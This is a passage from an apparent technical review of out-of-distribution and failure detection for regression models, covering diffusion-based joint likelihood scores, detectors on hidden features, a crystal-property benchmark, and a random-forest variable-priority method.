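Neither argument covers shifted data. The 99% in the example is a share of pairs from the training distribution, and a shift can make the remaining 1% common. If no kind of pair becomes more than C times as frequent as in training, the exceptions make up at most C% of the shifted pairs. With C = 10, the bound still covers at least 90% of the shifted pairs, but with C = 100 it guarantees nothing. If snow never occurred in training, no finite C exists for snowy images, so the guarantee is weakest for the data an OOD detector is meant to catch.

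The inequality also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a low likelihood permits a large error but does not imply one. A prediction can be accurate even for a rare input. Raonić and colleagues accept some false alarms of this kind in exchange for missing fewer large errors. They call the relation heuristic, acknowledge that its assumptions may fail in practice, and say that experiments are needed to establish whether the likelihood indicates the error.

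### When the output follows exactly from the input

The derivation also assumes that the pairs have an ordinary density, but many scientific problems violate this. In the wave-equation experiment, each training input is a sum of at most 784 simple waves with random amplitudes, and an exact formula gives the output from the same amplitudes. These amplitudes and one number for how fast the waves shrink with frequency determine the whole pair, so at most 785 numbers describe it, however fine the grid. The pairs therefore lie on a surface in a space with many more dimensions, and the density is infinite on that surface and zero everywhere else.

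Humidity forecasting differs in that a given input has a range of possible outputs, because the later humidity map depends on wind, temperature and pressure as well as the present humidity map.

A diffusion model can learn data that lie on a thin surface, even though such data have no density, because it trains on noisy versions that do. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) gives this explanation but notes that the score function grows without limit as the noise disappears. *Probability flow ODEs in score-based and reflected diffusion models* (2026) proves that the probability-flow equation breaks down at zero noise for data on a sphere. This result need not hold for data that only lie close to a surface.

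Solvers avoid the breakdown by stopping just short of zero noise, but the likelihood then depends on where they stop. For a point on the surface, each tenfold reduction in the remaining noise adds about 2.3 to the log density for every direction in which the data do not vary. Likelihoods are therefore comparable only if they are computed with the same stopping point.

The thinness also makes the log density more sensitive to small errors. Suppose the true output is exactly F(x), and the density model gives y a normal distribution around F(x) with standard deviation τ. A prediction with error e then has a log density e²/(2τ²) below the peak. For an error of 0.05, the drop is 12.5 if τ = 0.01 and 1,250 if τ = 0.001. Smaller errors cause the same drop as τ shrinks, and in the limit as τ approaches 0, no finite L satisfies the third step of the derivation.

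This sensitivity can help a detector, provided the diffusion model has learned F more accurately than the regression model has. If the diffusion model's learned surface is off by 0.05, a perfect prediction receives the same large penalty.

A single-number output can create a similar problem. To feed a class label into the diffusion model with a 32 × 32 image, Raonić and colleagues add a channel that repeats the label 1,024 times. These copies vary in only one direction, which can distort the likelihood. At run time they therefore fill the channel with labels drawn at random according to the classifier's probabilities. A distance network could repeat its estimate in the same way, but an ordinary regression model provides no probabilities for drawing random values.

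### A slow sine and a fast one

In the earlier example with a slow and a fast sine wave, Raonić and colleagues use the function

f(x) = sin(πx/2) for x < 0, and f(x) = sin(25πx) for x ≥ 0.

The inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, so p(x) is 0.5 on both sides. The fast side completes 12.5 cycles, with about 200 training points per cycle, so a lack of data does not explain why the regression network's predictions collapse towards 0 there.

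The diffusion model reproduces the full range of outputs instead of only their average, probably because its denoiser receives both x and a noisy version of the output. Even if the denoiser cannot determine where in the cycle x lies, it can learn which outputs occur on that side.

Raonić and colleagues evaluated the joint log-likelihood on a 128 × 128 grid of points (x, y). Its values range from about −2.5 to 1.5, and the highest lie along the true curve on the slow side.

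The outputs on the fast side are not quite evenly spread, because a sine wave spends more time near its peaks than near zero. Raonić and colleagues note that the density there is proportional to 1/√(1 − y²), and the table uses this formula. For the slow side, the table uses an assumed normal distribution around the curve with a standard deviation of 0.04, which roughly matches the highest values on their map.

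| Prediction | Input term | Output term | Joint log-likelihood | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow side, exact | −0.69 | 2.30 | 1.61 | 0 |
| Slow side, off by 0.1 | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.52 | 0.10 |
| Fast side, always 0 | −0.69 | −1.14 | −1.84 | 0.64 |
| Fast side, always 0.9 | −0.69 | −0.31 | −1.01 | 0.92 |

Accurate predictions on the slow side have a much higher joint likelihood than any prediction near zero on the fast side, so a threshold between the two likelihoods flags the fast side, where the network fails. The inputs have not shifted in this example, so it demonstrates failure detection rather than shift detection.

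The likelihood ranks poor predictions less reliably. On the fast side, a constant prediction of 0.9 has a higher likelihood than a constant prediction of 0, although its average error is larger. This is because the likelihood measures how common an output is for inputs of that kind, and outputs near 0.9 are more common than outputs near 0. A regression model that cannot follow the oscillation minimises its squared error by predicting the average, even where the average is an uncommon output.

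## How much the joint likelihood gained over the input likelihood

Raonić and colleagues compared the joint likelihood with the input likelihood on one problem, predicting the flow of simulated fluids. The joint likelihood separated reliable from unreliable predictions with an accuracy of 0.947, against 0.404 for the input likelihood. Much of this gain comes from a type of flow that was common in the training data but that the regression model still predicted badly, so the comparison measures how well the likelihoods detect bad predictions more than how well they detect distribution shift.

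### Six families of flows

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes over time. In this experiment, x is the velocity field at the start, on a two-dimensional square whose opposite edges connect, and y is the field seven snapshots later. The flows come from six families with different starting fields. The researchers trained the regression model and the diffusion model on a mixture of three families, with 18,000 simulated flows and nearly 3 million pairs of snapshots, and tested on all six.

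| Family | Starting field | In the training set? | Prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | Sine waves, with strong short waves | Yes | Mostly large |
| Gauss | 100 smooth vortices | Yes | Mostly small |
| Shear Layer | Bands of fluid sliding past each other | Yes | Mostly small |
| Moderate Sines | Sine waves, with weaker short waves | No | Mostly large |
| Brownian | Random field | No | Mostly small |
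| PwC (piecewise constant) | Grid of squares, each with its own constant rotation | No | Mostly small |

In Sines, the shortest waves are typically about a third as strong as the longest, compared with a tenth in Moderate Sines. This makes the Sines flows more chaotic, and 18,000 training flows were too few for the regression model to predict them accurately.

The regression model can predict the final snapshot in seven steps, using each prediction as the next input, or directly in one step. The researchers measured the error of the stepwise prediction, but their score averages the joint log-likelihoods of both predictions. They included the direct one because, in a separate test with models trained only on Moderate Sines, a score based on the stepwise prediction alone accepted some Gauss flows with relative errors above 20%.

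### What the accuracy figures count

The paper judges its OOD labels by the size of the prediction error. An error counts as large if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the errors on a small set of reference samples. The likelihood threshold is 1.5 standard deviations below the median likelihood of the same samples. Accuracy is the share of test predictions that the detector labels correctly, by flagging those with large errors and accepting those with small ones.

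For the mixed flows, the reference samples came only from Gauss and Shear Layer. The researchers left out Sines, one of the three training families, because its errors were so large.

The paper's "FPR" measures how often the detector accepts a prediction with a large error, whereas a false-positive rate normally describes false alarms. Its "FNR" measures how often the detector flags a prediction with a small error. Both are fractions of all test predictions, so accuracy, FPR and FNR should add up to 1. They do in 11 of the 12 threshold settings that the paper lists for its wave-equation experiment, and the remaining row probably contains a misprint.

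The paper also reports an "FDR" without defining it. For the diffusion-based scores, the figures are consistent with FDR being the share of large-error predictions that the detector accepts. If so, dividing FPR by FDR gives the share of test predictions with large errors, which for the mixed flows is about 35% with each of these scores. Equal numbers of test flows from each family would give about the same share, since two of the six families have mostly large errors.

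### The comparison on mixed flows

Besides the likelihood, the paper tests four other scores that a diffusion model can provide, three of them from earlier work. As the probability-flow equation moves a point w towards noise, the denoiser D provides an estimate of the noise in it,

ε = (w − D(w; σ))/σ.

One score, which the paper calls curvature, measures how fast ε changes along the path. The researchers introduced a second, the size of the sum of ε over the steps. A third combines these two, and a fourth adds up the size of ε at each step. None of them requires the divergence that makes the likelihood slow to compute. All four work for inputs alone or for pairs of input and prediction, so the researchers could test them and the likelihood with and without the output.

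The table converts the published rates to counts per 1,000 test predictions. The last two rows are approximate and show what a detector would achieve without using the data.

| Detector | Correct | Accepted despite a large error | Flagged despite a small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood | 947 | 9 | 44 |
| Four other joint scores | 786–788 | 20–22 | 190–194 |
| Input likelihood | 404 | 187 | 409 |
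| Four other input-only scores | 484–487 | 339–345 | 168–175 |
| Accept everything | 650 | 350 | 0 |
| Flag everything | 350 | 0 | 650 |

Including the output improved the accuracy of all five scores, by 0.54 for the likelihood and about 0.30 for the four alternatives. Since all of them improved, the gain is unlikely to depend on a peculiarity of the likelihood calculation.

The input-only scores did worse than accepting every prediction. The input likelihood flagged about 48% of the predictions with large errors but about 63% of those with small errors. The other four scores flagged at most 2.4% of the predictions with large errors and about 26% of those with small errors. Raonić and colleagues conclude that input-only scores "completely fail" on this dataset. That is true of the scores as failure detectors at these thresholds, but the paper reports no AUROC for them, so it does not show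 how they would perform at other thresholds.

### Why the input likelihood did so badly

Failure detection and shift detection require opposite answers on three of the six families. The regression model predicts Sines badly even though it was in the training set, and predicts Brownian and PwC well even though they were not. A perfect shift detector would accept Sines and flag the other two, and all three decisions would count as mistakes in the paper's evaluation. With equal numbers of flows from each family, its accuracy would be about 50%.

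The input likelihood was higher for Sines than for any other family. A shift detector should accept these inputs, since they come from the training distribution, so the score fails here only as a predictor of errors.

Failure detection is the right target by Guérin and colleagues' standard, but a test of failure detection cannot show which detector better recognises shifted data.

The input-only scores did not detect shift well either. If about half of the large errors belong to Moderate Sines, the four alternative scores must have accepted at least 95% of that family, although it was absent from the training set. This may be because its short waves are weaker than those of Sines, and generative models often score smoother inputs as in-distribution.

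The joint likelihood was low for Sines even though the input likelihood was high, so the difference almost certainly comes from the output term, log p(ŷ|x), which the paper does not report separately. The explanation is probably the same as for the fast sine wave in the one-dimensional example. A chaotic flow can develop in many ways from similar starting fields, so the diffusion model spreads its probability over many outputs and gives each one a low density.

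The choice of reference samples also matters. If the researchers had included Sines, about a third of the reference errors would have been large, and the 95th percentile would have fallen among them, so most Sines predictions would have counted as acceptable. The likelihood threshold would also have been lower, so the detector would have accepted more Sines predictions.

Leaving Sines out is reasonable for failure detection because engineers have the true outputs for their training data and can check which families the regression model predicts badly. However, they could use the same knowledge to build an input-only detector, for example by fitting its density model to Gauss and Shear Layer inputs alone, so that Sines would be outside its training data. Such a detector might also flag Brownian and PwC, which the regression model predicts well, so the joint likelihood could still perform better.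 The paper does not test this stronger baseline.

### Results on the other datasets

The paper reports an input-only detector for only one dataset, the mixed flows. The other experiments compare joint scores with one another, so they show how well joint scores work but not how much the output contributes.

The next table gives accuracy, with AUROC in brackets. For AUROC, the positive cases are predictions with large errors. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of either accepting everything or flagging everything, whichever is more accurate.

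| Dataset | Joint likelihood | Joint curvature | Joint sum of noise sizes | Better fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed flows | 0.947 (0.992) | 0.788 (0.918) | 0.788 (0.891) | 0.65 |
| Flows, trained on PwC only | 0.994 (0.999) | 0.988 (0.999) | 0.989 (0.999) | 0.67 |
| Waves | 0.855 (0.936) | 0.864 (0.912) | 0.892 (0.946) | 0.70 |
| Humidity | 0.956 (0.992) | 0.989 (0.998) | 0.987 (0.998) | 0.75 |
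| Brain scans | 0.743 (0.808) | 0.789 (0.808) | 0.772 (0.782) | 0.71 |

Raonić and colleagues call the joint likelihood the most robust score because it has the best averages, including an accuracy of 0.899 compared with 0.886 for the next best score. Without the mixed flows, its average accuracy is 0.887, below the 0.910 for the sum of noise sizes and 0.908 for curvature. Its average AUROC is still slightly higher, at 0.934 against 0.931. Engineers who need a fast detector could therefore reasonably start with one of the joint scores that take less compute, although these can fall well behind when the training data is varied, as they did on the mixed flows.

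The paper also tests a classifier trained on 112 test samples with known errors. Its average accuracy was only 0.617. On datasets with several test groups, its training samples came from only half of the groups, so the comparison is little evidence of the accuracy achievable with true outputs from every group.

**Waves.** Each starting field has two settings, the number K of frequencies in each direction and the rate r at which the waves shrink with frequency. In training, K was between 20 and 28 and r between 0.75 and 0.85. The test ranges were wider, 16 to 32 for K and 0.675 to 0.925 for r. About 21% of the test fields (0.40 × 9/17) have both settings within the training ranges, yet about 70% of the predictions have small errors. Therefore, at least 49% of the test fields have a setting outside its training range but are still predicted well.

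A detector that flagged exactly the fields outside the training ranges would have an accuracy of at most 51% by the paper's measure, so this experiment is again a test of failure detection. The flagged fields mostly had low r and high K, meaning many strong short waves. Those are properties of the input, so an input-only score might also have flagged these fields.

A test on the waves measured how much the threshold matters. With the threshold 1 standard deviation below the median, the detector accepted 19 large-error predictions per 1,000 and flagged 154 accurate ones. At 2 standard deviations, it accepted 69 and flagged 66. Accuracy changed only from 0.827 to 0.865, which doesn't reflect the more than threefold rise in accepted large-error predictions.

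The definition of a large error has a similar effect. With the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations, lowering the error cut-off from the 95th to the 75th percentile of the reference errors raised the number of accepted large-error predictions from 40 to 133 per 1,000. Users who can tolerate less error therefore also need a stricter likelihood threshold.

The regression model learned to forecast humidity from South American data for 2016 to 2021. The researchers tested it on 2023 data from South America, Australia and Oceania, Africa, and Asia. The detector flagged most maps from Australia and Oceania and all those from Africa and Asia. The published rates imply that about three quarters of the test predictions had large errors, which matches the fact that three of the four regions were unfamiliar. Because the large errors nearly coincide with the unfamiliar regions, a detector that only identified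 whether the input came from South America would probably do almost as well.

In the brain scan task, a network produces a mask by classifying each pixel of a scan as tumour or not. The network learned from one type of scan of aggressive tumours. The tests added a different type of scan, less aggressive tumours, and slices seen from the side. The joint likelihood's accuracy was 0.743, only slightly better than the 0.71 from accepting every mask.

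The detector was more useful for the worst failures, such as masks that miss the tumour completely, and flagged 74% of them. Raising the threshold to the median of the reference likelihoods increased this to 83% but lowered overall accuracy to 0.659. The researchers chose the intermediate setting, a quarter of a standard deviation below the median, after comparing results on the test scans. The published figures may therefore be somewhat optimistic.

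### Comparison with dropout

The paper also compares the joint likelihood with two methods that use random variation in the regression model's predictions. *Monte Carlo dropout* switches off random parts of the network, repeats the prediction several times and uses the spread as the score. *Rate-In* refines this by adjusting, for each input, how much of each layer to switch off. For this test, the researchers retrained the wave network with dropout.

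| Method | Random samples | Time per input | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint likelihood | 2 | 0.020 s | 0.955 |
| Joint likelihood | 32 | 0.211 s | 0.955 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2 | 0.002 s | 0.642 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 32 | 0.028 s | 0.526 |
| Rate-In | 2 | 0.120 s | 0.714 |
| Rate-In | 32 | 0.150 s | 0.816 |

The joint likelihood clearly performed best, and with two random vectors it was also faster than Rate-In. But Monte Carlo dropout became less accurate with more samples, which is surprising because more samples should give a steadier estimate of the spread. The baseline may have been poorly tuned for the wave network. The comparison also covers only one dataset and omits other ways of estimating a regression model's uncertainty.

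### When bad predictions receive high likelihoods

The likelihood paradox can also affect joint scores. Raonić and colleagues trained a classifier and a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on SVHN house numbers. In one comparison, they filled the diffusion model's label channel with the classifier's most probable class. The house numbers generally had higher joint likelihoods than the CIFAR-10 photographs, even though every class predicted for them was wrong. The CIFAR-10 class that the classifier recognised best had the lowest median likelihood of the ten.

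The researchers attributed this to the image background and to the label channel, which is a very simple pattern because it repeats one number. Their usual random labels make the channel noisy when the classifier is uncertain. With those labels, house numbers no longer had the higher likelihoods, but the likelihoods of the two groups still overlapped.

Separation improved when the researchers kept only CIFAR-10 images that the classifier labelled correctly with at least 90% confidence. This filter made the task easier by removing the ordinary images most likely to cause false alarms. A deployed system could apply the confidence threshold but could not check whether a label was correct.

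With the noisy labels, the joint likelihood did track accuracy across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The researchers had removed 90% of the truck images from the training set, and trucks had the lowest accuracy. Cats also had low accuracy and low likelihoods, although the training set contained the usual number of cat images.

The detector failed more seriously on the brain scans. The researchers normally replaced the background of the training scans with weak random noise. When they retrained the diffusion model on unaltered scans for comparison, it gave many of the highest likelihoods to predictions that missed the tumour entirely. The detector tended to flag predictions with small errors instead. Most pixels in a correct mask are tumour-free, so an empty mask is a simple and fairly typical output. An empty mask was always wrong in this test because every slice contained at least 50 tumour pixels.

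With the noise, high likelihoods generally corresponded to small errors. The researchers used it only to train the diffusion model and left the scans unaltered at run time. Adding the noise requires knowing which pixels are background, which is clear in a brain scan but not in a velocity field, where every point matters.

A similar failure is possible in regression. A network that cannot predict the details tends to predict an average, as with the fast sine wave, and an average of many fields is smooth. The humidity forecasts, for example, lacked the fine structure of the real maps. If the diffusion model assigns high density to smooth fields, it could give a blurred, wrong prediction a higher likelihood than a detailed, nearly correct one. The flow and wave experiments did not show this reversal, but engineers should check for it before relying on the score.

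Likelihoods also differ between regression models for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as they did for the wave network C-FNO, so engineers should recalculate the threshold whenever they replace the regression model, even if they keep the diffusion model.

### From a likelihood to an estimated error

With a few true outputs from the shifted data, the likelihood can provide an estimate of the error as well as an alarm. Raonić and colleagues took about 64 test samples and fitted the curve

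error = a·exp(−b·L) + c,

where L is the joint log-likelihood and a, b and c are constants. For one wave field with L = 19.78, the curve gave an error of 0.10 ± 0.02, and the actual error was 0.097. For another with L = 16.12, it gave 0.21 ± 0.02, and the actual error was 0.227.

Between these two fields, the likelihood fell by a factor of about 39 and the error rose by a factor of 2.3. The theoretical bound does not predict how fast the error rises as the likelihood falls, so the curve has to be fitted to data. The margin of ±0.02 is the 75th percentile of the deviations on the fitted samples, so about a quarter of those samples deviated by more.

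For the mixed flows, the researchers fitted the curve to 11 samples from each of the six families, so the fit included every kind of shift in the test. A new kind of shift could follow a different curve. They also fitted curves to 64 training samples from the waves and the PwC flows. These curves can help engineers find the hardest cases within the training distribution.

### Evidence from later work

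An input likelihood can track errors well on other problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (Graber, Armegioiu and colleagues, 2025) examines proteins with small molecules bound to them. Mishra co-wrote both this paper and the one on joint likelihoods. A regression model called GEMS predicted how strongly each molecule binds. A diffusion model learned only the structures of the complexes, without binding strengths or GEMS predictions, so its likelihood was an input-only score.

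Graber and colleagues held out seven protein families from training and also used two less shifted test sets. Across eight of these nine sets, the median input log-likelihood had a correlation of −0.88 with the mean absolute error of GEMS. With only eight points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly −0.98 to −0.46 under the usual assumptions. The researchers left out the ninth set, a family of enzymes called carbonic anhydrases, after finding that its likelihoods were higher than those of the training data, which they attributed to the simplicity of its complexes.

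This result is compatible with the one on mixed flows. The protein families least like the training data also tended to have the largest errors, so a measure of unfamiliarity could predict the errors. But in the mixed-flow result, one of the hardest families of flows was in the training set. An input likelihood is most likely to predict errors when they come from a lack of similar training data, and least likely to when some familiar inputs are harder.

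Graber and colleagues corrected the problem with carbonic anhydrases without using predictions. They combined the likelihood with 18 measurements of the path from data to noise, such as its length and smoothness, and detected that family with an AUROC of 0.951. Across eight test sets, the AUROC ranged from 0.639 to 0.963. They trained this detector on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar complexes, whereas the joint likelihood used a simple threshold. Rate-In, applied to GEMS, had an AUROC below 0.5 on three of the eight sets. These AUROCs measure shift detection, so they are not comparable with the accuracies on flows.

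*TASTE* (2026) also takes the task into account. It combines a model of the input distribution with the deployed regression model to measure how a shift affects that model, but it is a different method, not a replication. Javid and colleagues list several newer signals from diffusion models, including how strongly a score's curvature varies and whether its results stay consistent when the input is transformed. Researchers could try adapting these to pairs of inputs and predictions, as Raonić and colleagues did with path curvature.

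No independent group seems to have repeated the comparison on mixed flows. A replication could report the input and output terms separately for each family, with AUROC for detecting shift and for detecting large errors. This would show whether log p(ŷ|x) alone detects the failures on these flows as well as the joint likelihood does.

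## Detectors built on what the regression model has learned

A regression network converts its input into internal numbers, called hidden features, and computes its prediction from them. A detector can score these features instead of the raw input. Because the network learns them by training to predict the true output, they tend to keep information relevant to that output and lose the rest. This can make a harmful shift easier to detect, but it can also remove all evidence of a shift. These detectors have worked well on synthetic images, added little on real ones, and performed close to chance on crystals.

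### What training keeps and what it removes

The features in the network's last hidden layer, g(x), are often called the *embedding* of x. A detector that scores g(x) is neither input-only nor joint, because it needs the regression model but never compares ŷ with the outputs that usually go with x.

The network computes g(x) from x and ŷ from g(x), so the data-processing inequality applies twice:

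TV(f(P), f(Q)) ≤ TV(g(P), g(Q)) ≤ TV(P, Q).

An ideal detector can detect a shift from the model's features at least as well as from its prediction, but no better than from the input.

Real detectors can do better with the features than with the whole input because fewer unshifted coordinates dilute the shift. In the earlier example with 100 coordinates, suppose the network keeps ten, including x₁. A detector that uses the squared length of the features then flags about half of the inputs in which x₁ has shifted by 3, compared with 16% for one that uses the squared length of the whole input. If one of the other 90 coordinates shifts instead, the features don't change, so the detector flags only 5% of the shifted inputs, which is its false-alarm rate.

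Shrinking the unneeded coordinates does not always have the same effect as removing them. If the network multiplies them by 0.01, they have almost no effect on Euclidean distance. But the Mahalanobis distance rescales each direction by its spread in the training data, which undoes the shrinking and brings back the full dilution.

### A Gaussian mixture on hidden features

Pleiss and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Network Out-of-Distribution Detection for Regression Tasks*, applied a density detector to the hidden features of regression networks. The density model is a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of normal distributions:

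p(g) = Σₖ πₖ N(g; μₖ, Σₖ).

Each component k has its own weight, centre and covariance. The detector flags x when the density at g(x) is low. Fitting the detector requires no shifted data and no change to the regression network.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested this idea on images. They adjusted their networks' 90% prediction intervals until the intervals contained the true output for exactly 90% of held-back images. They then fitted a mixture of four components to 512 hidden features and rejected any image whose score was above the 95th percentile of the held-back scores, so about 5% of ordinary images were rejected. The detector succeeded if the intervals for the accepted images still contained the true output about 90% of the time, so this is mainly a test of failure detection.

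In one synthetic test, the network learned to count cells in images with 50 to 150 cells, then was tested on images with 1 to 200. In a medical test, it learned to estimate the volume of a heart chamber from ultrasound images taken at the end of a contraction, then was tested on images of the full chamber. In both cases, the range of true outputs changed between training and testing. The last column of the table is an approximation calculated from the other figures.

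| Test | Images accepted | Coverage, all images | Coverage, accepted images | Coverage, rejected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell counts | 54% | 54% | 89% | 13% |
| Heart volumes | 71% | 73% | 75% | 68% |

On the cell images, the detector rejected nearly all the images for which the intervals failed. On the heart images, it rejected 29%, far more than the 5% expected without a shift, so it detected part of the shift. But the intervals were almost as unreliable for the images it accepted as for those it rejected.

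Across the benchmark, coverage with the mixture was almost perfect on all six synthetic datasets but improved only marginally on the six real ones. A nearest-neighbour score on the same features helped less than the mixture on the synthetic images. The network's own predicted variance was a worse score than the mixture on both synthetic and real data.

Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model, but they leave the question open. Alternatively, the features may no longer contain the evidence that an input is out of distribution, in which case no density model fitted to them would help.

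### Crystals and the MOOD benchmark

Yu and colleagues designed their benchmark to separate these two explanations. They trained four graph neural networks, which represent a crystal as atoms linked to their neighbours, to predict five properties. They used fifteen rules to divide the crystals by composition, such as whether they contain oxygen, or by structure, such as whether they are cubic. For each rule, they took the training data from the larger group and treated the smaller one as OOD. Dropping groups with fewer than 50 crystals left 264 combinations of network, property and rule. They trained the networks from three random starting points and averaged the results.

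The 15 detectors scored embeddings of 64 to 256 numbers. The best one used cosine similarity to compare the direction of an embedding with that of the most similar training embedding. Its AUROC averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of the settings. A normalizing flow fitted to the embeddings reached 0.520, and a Mahalanobis score based on a Gaussian mixture reached 0.513.

The crystals contain all the information needed for perfect detection, because each rule is based on a fixed property of the crystal. Applying the rule to the input would give an AUROC of 1. Either the networks had removed this information from the embeddings or the detectors failed to find it.

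To find out which, Yu and colleagues trained *supervised probes*, classifiers that learn to separate familiar from held-out crystals using labelled embeddings of both, and tested each probe on crystals not used to train it. A probe cannot serve as a detector, because it needs examples of the shift in advance, but it shows whether the embeddings contain usable evidence of that shift.

A task has a *method bottleneck* if the probe's mean AUROC is at least 0.55 and at least 0.05 above the average detector's, which means the evidence is present but the detectors miss it. It has an *encoder bottleneck* if the probe's mean AUROC is below 0.55, which suggests that the network did not preserve the evidence.

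| Predicted property | Linear probe | Average detector | Cosine detector | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | Method |
| Shear modulus | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | Method |
| Bulk modulus | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | Encoder |
| Formation energy of perovskites | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | Encoder |
| Phonon frequency | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | Encoder |

The "method" labels depend on comparing the probe with the average detector. The probe beat the cosine detector by only 0.03 to 0.04, so neither task would get that label if the probe were compared with the best detector instead. Results also varied much more between settings than the averages suggest. Probes came close to an AUROC of 1 in some settings, but a permutation test found clear evidence of separation in only 16 of 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of 60 for shear modulus. A neural-network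 probe gave nearly the same results as the linear one.

Yu and colleagues explain the pattern through physics. Refractive index depends strongly on which elements a crystal contains, so the network has to preserve information about composition. Bulk modulus, the resistance to uniform compression, depends mainly on density and average bond stiffness, so a network can predict it without keeping the details that distinguish, say, a nitride from an oxide. In the three tasks with an encoder bottleneck, the probes stayed near chance even when the chemical compositions of the two groups differed greatly.

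The bulk-modulus result still needs an independent check. The network computes its prediction from the embedding, so if a probe cannot separate the groups, the predicted bulk modulus should barely separate them either. That is surprising for groups such as nitrides, many of which are unusually stiff.

Some held-out groups were also not very unusual. Highly symmetric crystals tend to lie near the centre of the training data, and in several settings they were closer to the average training crystal than a random sample of familiar crystals was. A distance detector is unlikely to identify such crystals as OOD. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a more serious flaw in a classification benchmark, whose "OOD" set included a class from the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

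### When the error grows

The detectors did better when the shift harmed the predictions. Across the 153 settings where the average error was larger on held-out crystals, the cosine detector's AUROC rose by about 0.60 for each tenfold increase in the ratio of held-out to familiar error, or about 0.18 for each doubling. The error ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC in these settings, compared with 27% across all 264.

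This is plausibly because shifts that move the embedding away from the training data also tend to disturb the prediction. Engineers cannot use this relationship to predict whether a detector will work, because computing the error ratio requires true outputs from the shifted data.

Yu and colleagues also tested withholding predictions for the crystals with the most unusual embeddings. On a scale where random rejection scores 0 and rejecting the largest errors first scores 1, eight of the detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. These eight were therefore somewhat useful for failure detection, though they barely detected the shifts.

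None of the 15 detectors models the output jointly with the input, so the benchmark does not show how a joint likelihood would perform on crystals. Including ŷ with the embedding would add no information, because the network computes ŷ from the embedding. A separate model of the input and output, trained on the crystals themselves, could retain information that the embedding discards.

### Do learned features answer the wrong question?

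Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the whole approach is flawed. A feature detector measures whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, not whether the input comes from another distribution. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has the features that distinguish the two.

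Li and colleagues identify two ways for feature detectors to fail. First, familiar and unfamiliar inputs can have the same features. They trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then tested it on dogs. The features of dogs overlapped heavily with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537. They also tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. Even a linear classifier trained on the features of both familiar and OOD images could not fully separate the harder OOD collections. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible, but their test shows only that no linear rule removes it.

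Second, irrelevant features can again dilute the useful ones. When the researchers used both familiar and OOD images to select the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one OOD collection made detection worse on others. Engineers who do not know which shift to expect therefore cannot make this selection reliably.

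These two failures correspond closely to the encoder and method bottlenecks in crystals. Li and colleagues demonstrated both failures on classifiers, but neither depends on the output being a class, because training favors features that help predict y, whatever kind of output y is. The loss of information could be greater in regression, since the last layer needs only one direction in feature space to produce a single number, whereas separating 1,000 classes takes many. However, a regression network doesn't have to discard the other directions.

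Their criticism of uncertainty scores applies less directly to regression. A classifier can be uncertain about a familiar but ambiguous image and confident about an unfamiliar one. An ordinary regression network does not estimate its uncertainty, but one that predicts its own variance can have both problems. This may be why the predicted variance was such a weak score in the tests by Gustafsson and colleagues.

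A missed shift is also not always harmful in regression. A classifier is always wrong about an object from a class it has never seen, but a distance network may be right about an unfamiliar kind of vehicle, for instance if it relies on where the wheels touch the road. In that case, it doesn't matter if the features fail to show that the vehicle is unfamiliar. But if the network relies on apparent size, the double-sized car may produce the same features as an ordinary car at half the distance, in which case no detector that reads only those features can flag the error.

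The argument is therefore strong against using hidden features to detect shifts in general, but weaker against using them to find bad predictions, because the prediction is sometimes still good when the features stay ordinary under a shift.

### Distance along the variables that matter

For tabular data, a detector can keep the original input and give more weight to the variables that matter for prediction. Lu and Ishwaran (2025) do this in *General OOD Detection via Model-aware and Subspace-aware Variable Priority* with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree divides the input space into boxes with rules such as x₁ > 3 and x₅ < 1.

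The outPro method first identifies which variables are relevant. It removes one variable's limits from a box and compares the training outputs in the enlarged box with those in the original. If the outputs differ clearly, the variable is relevant. This step produces a set S of relevant variables, each with a weight w.

To score a new input x, outPro finds every box that contains x and enlarges each one along each relevant variable in turn. It then counts how often each training point falls in the enlarged boxes. If a training point appears n times in total, and a share pₛ of these appearances comes from enlarging variable s, its similarity to x is

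W = n Σₛ pₛ(1 − pₛ).

Suppose there is one box and three relevant variables. A training point that falls in all three enlarged boxes has n = 3 and shares of 1/3 each, so W = 2. A point that falls in only two has n = 2 and shares of 1/2 each, so W = 1. The first point ranks higher because it is close to x in more of the relevant variables.

The final score is the average distance from x to the K training points with the highest W, where K is typically 50 or more. Lu and Ishwaran tried six distances, including the weighted Manhattan distance

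D(x, x*) = Σₛ wₛ|xₛ − x*ₛ|,

where x* is one of these training points. Irrelevant variables do not enter the distance, so they cannot dilute it.

Their first test used a simulated regression problem with five relevant and five irrelevant inputs, all uniform between 0 and 1. The researchers shifted the most predictive input by between 0.05 and 2 standard deviations, and counted a point as an anomaly only if the shifted input fell outside the range from 0 to 1. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct at different shares of anomalies detected. For every size of shift, the best detector was a version of outPro that multiplies the distances along the variables. At the smallest shift, three versions of outPro took the top three places, followed by nearest neighbours on a neural network's hidden features and then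 the plain Mahalanobis distance.

They then created three kinds of anomaly in 61 regression datasets with 10 to 124 variables:

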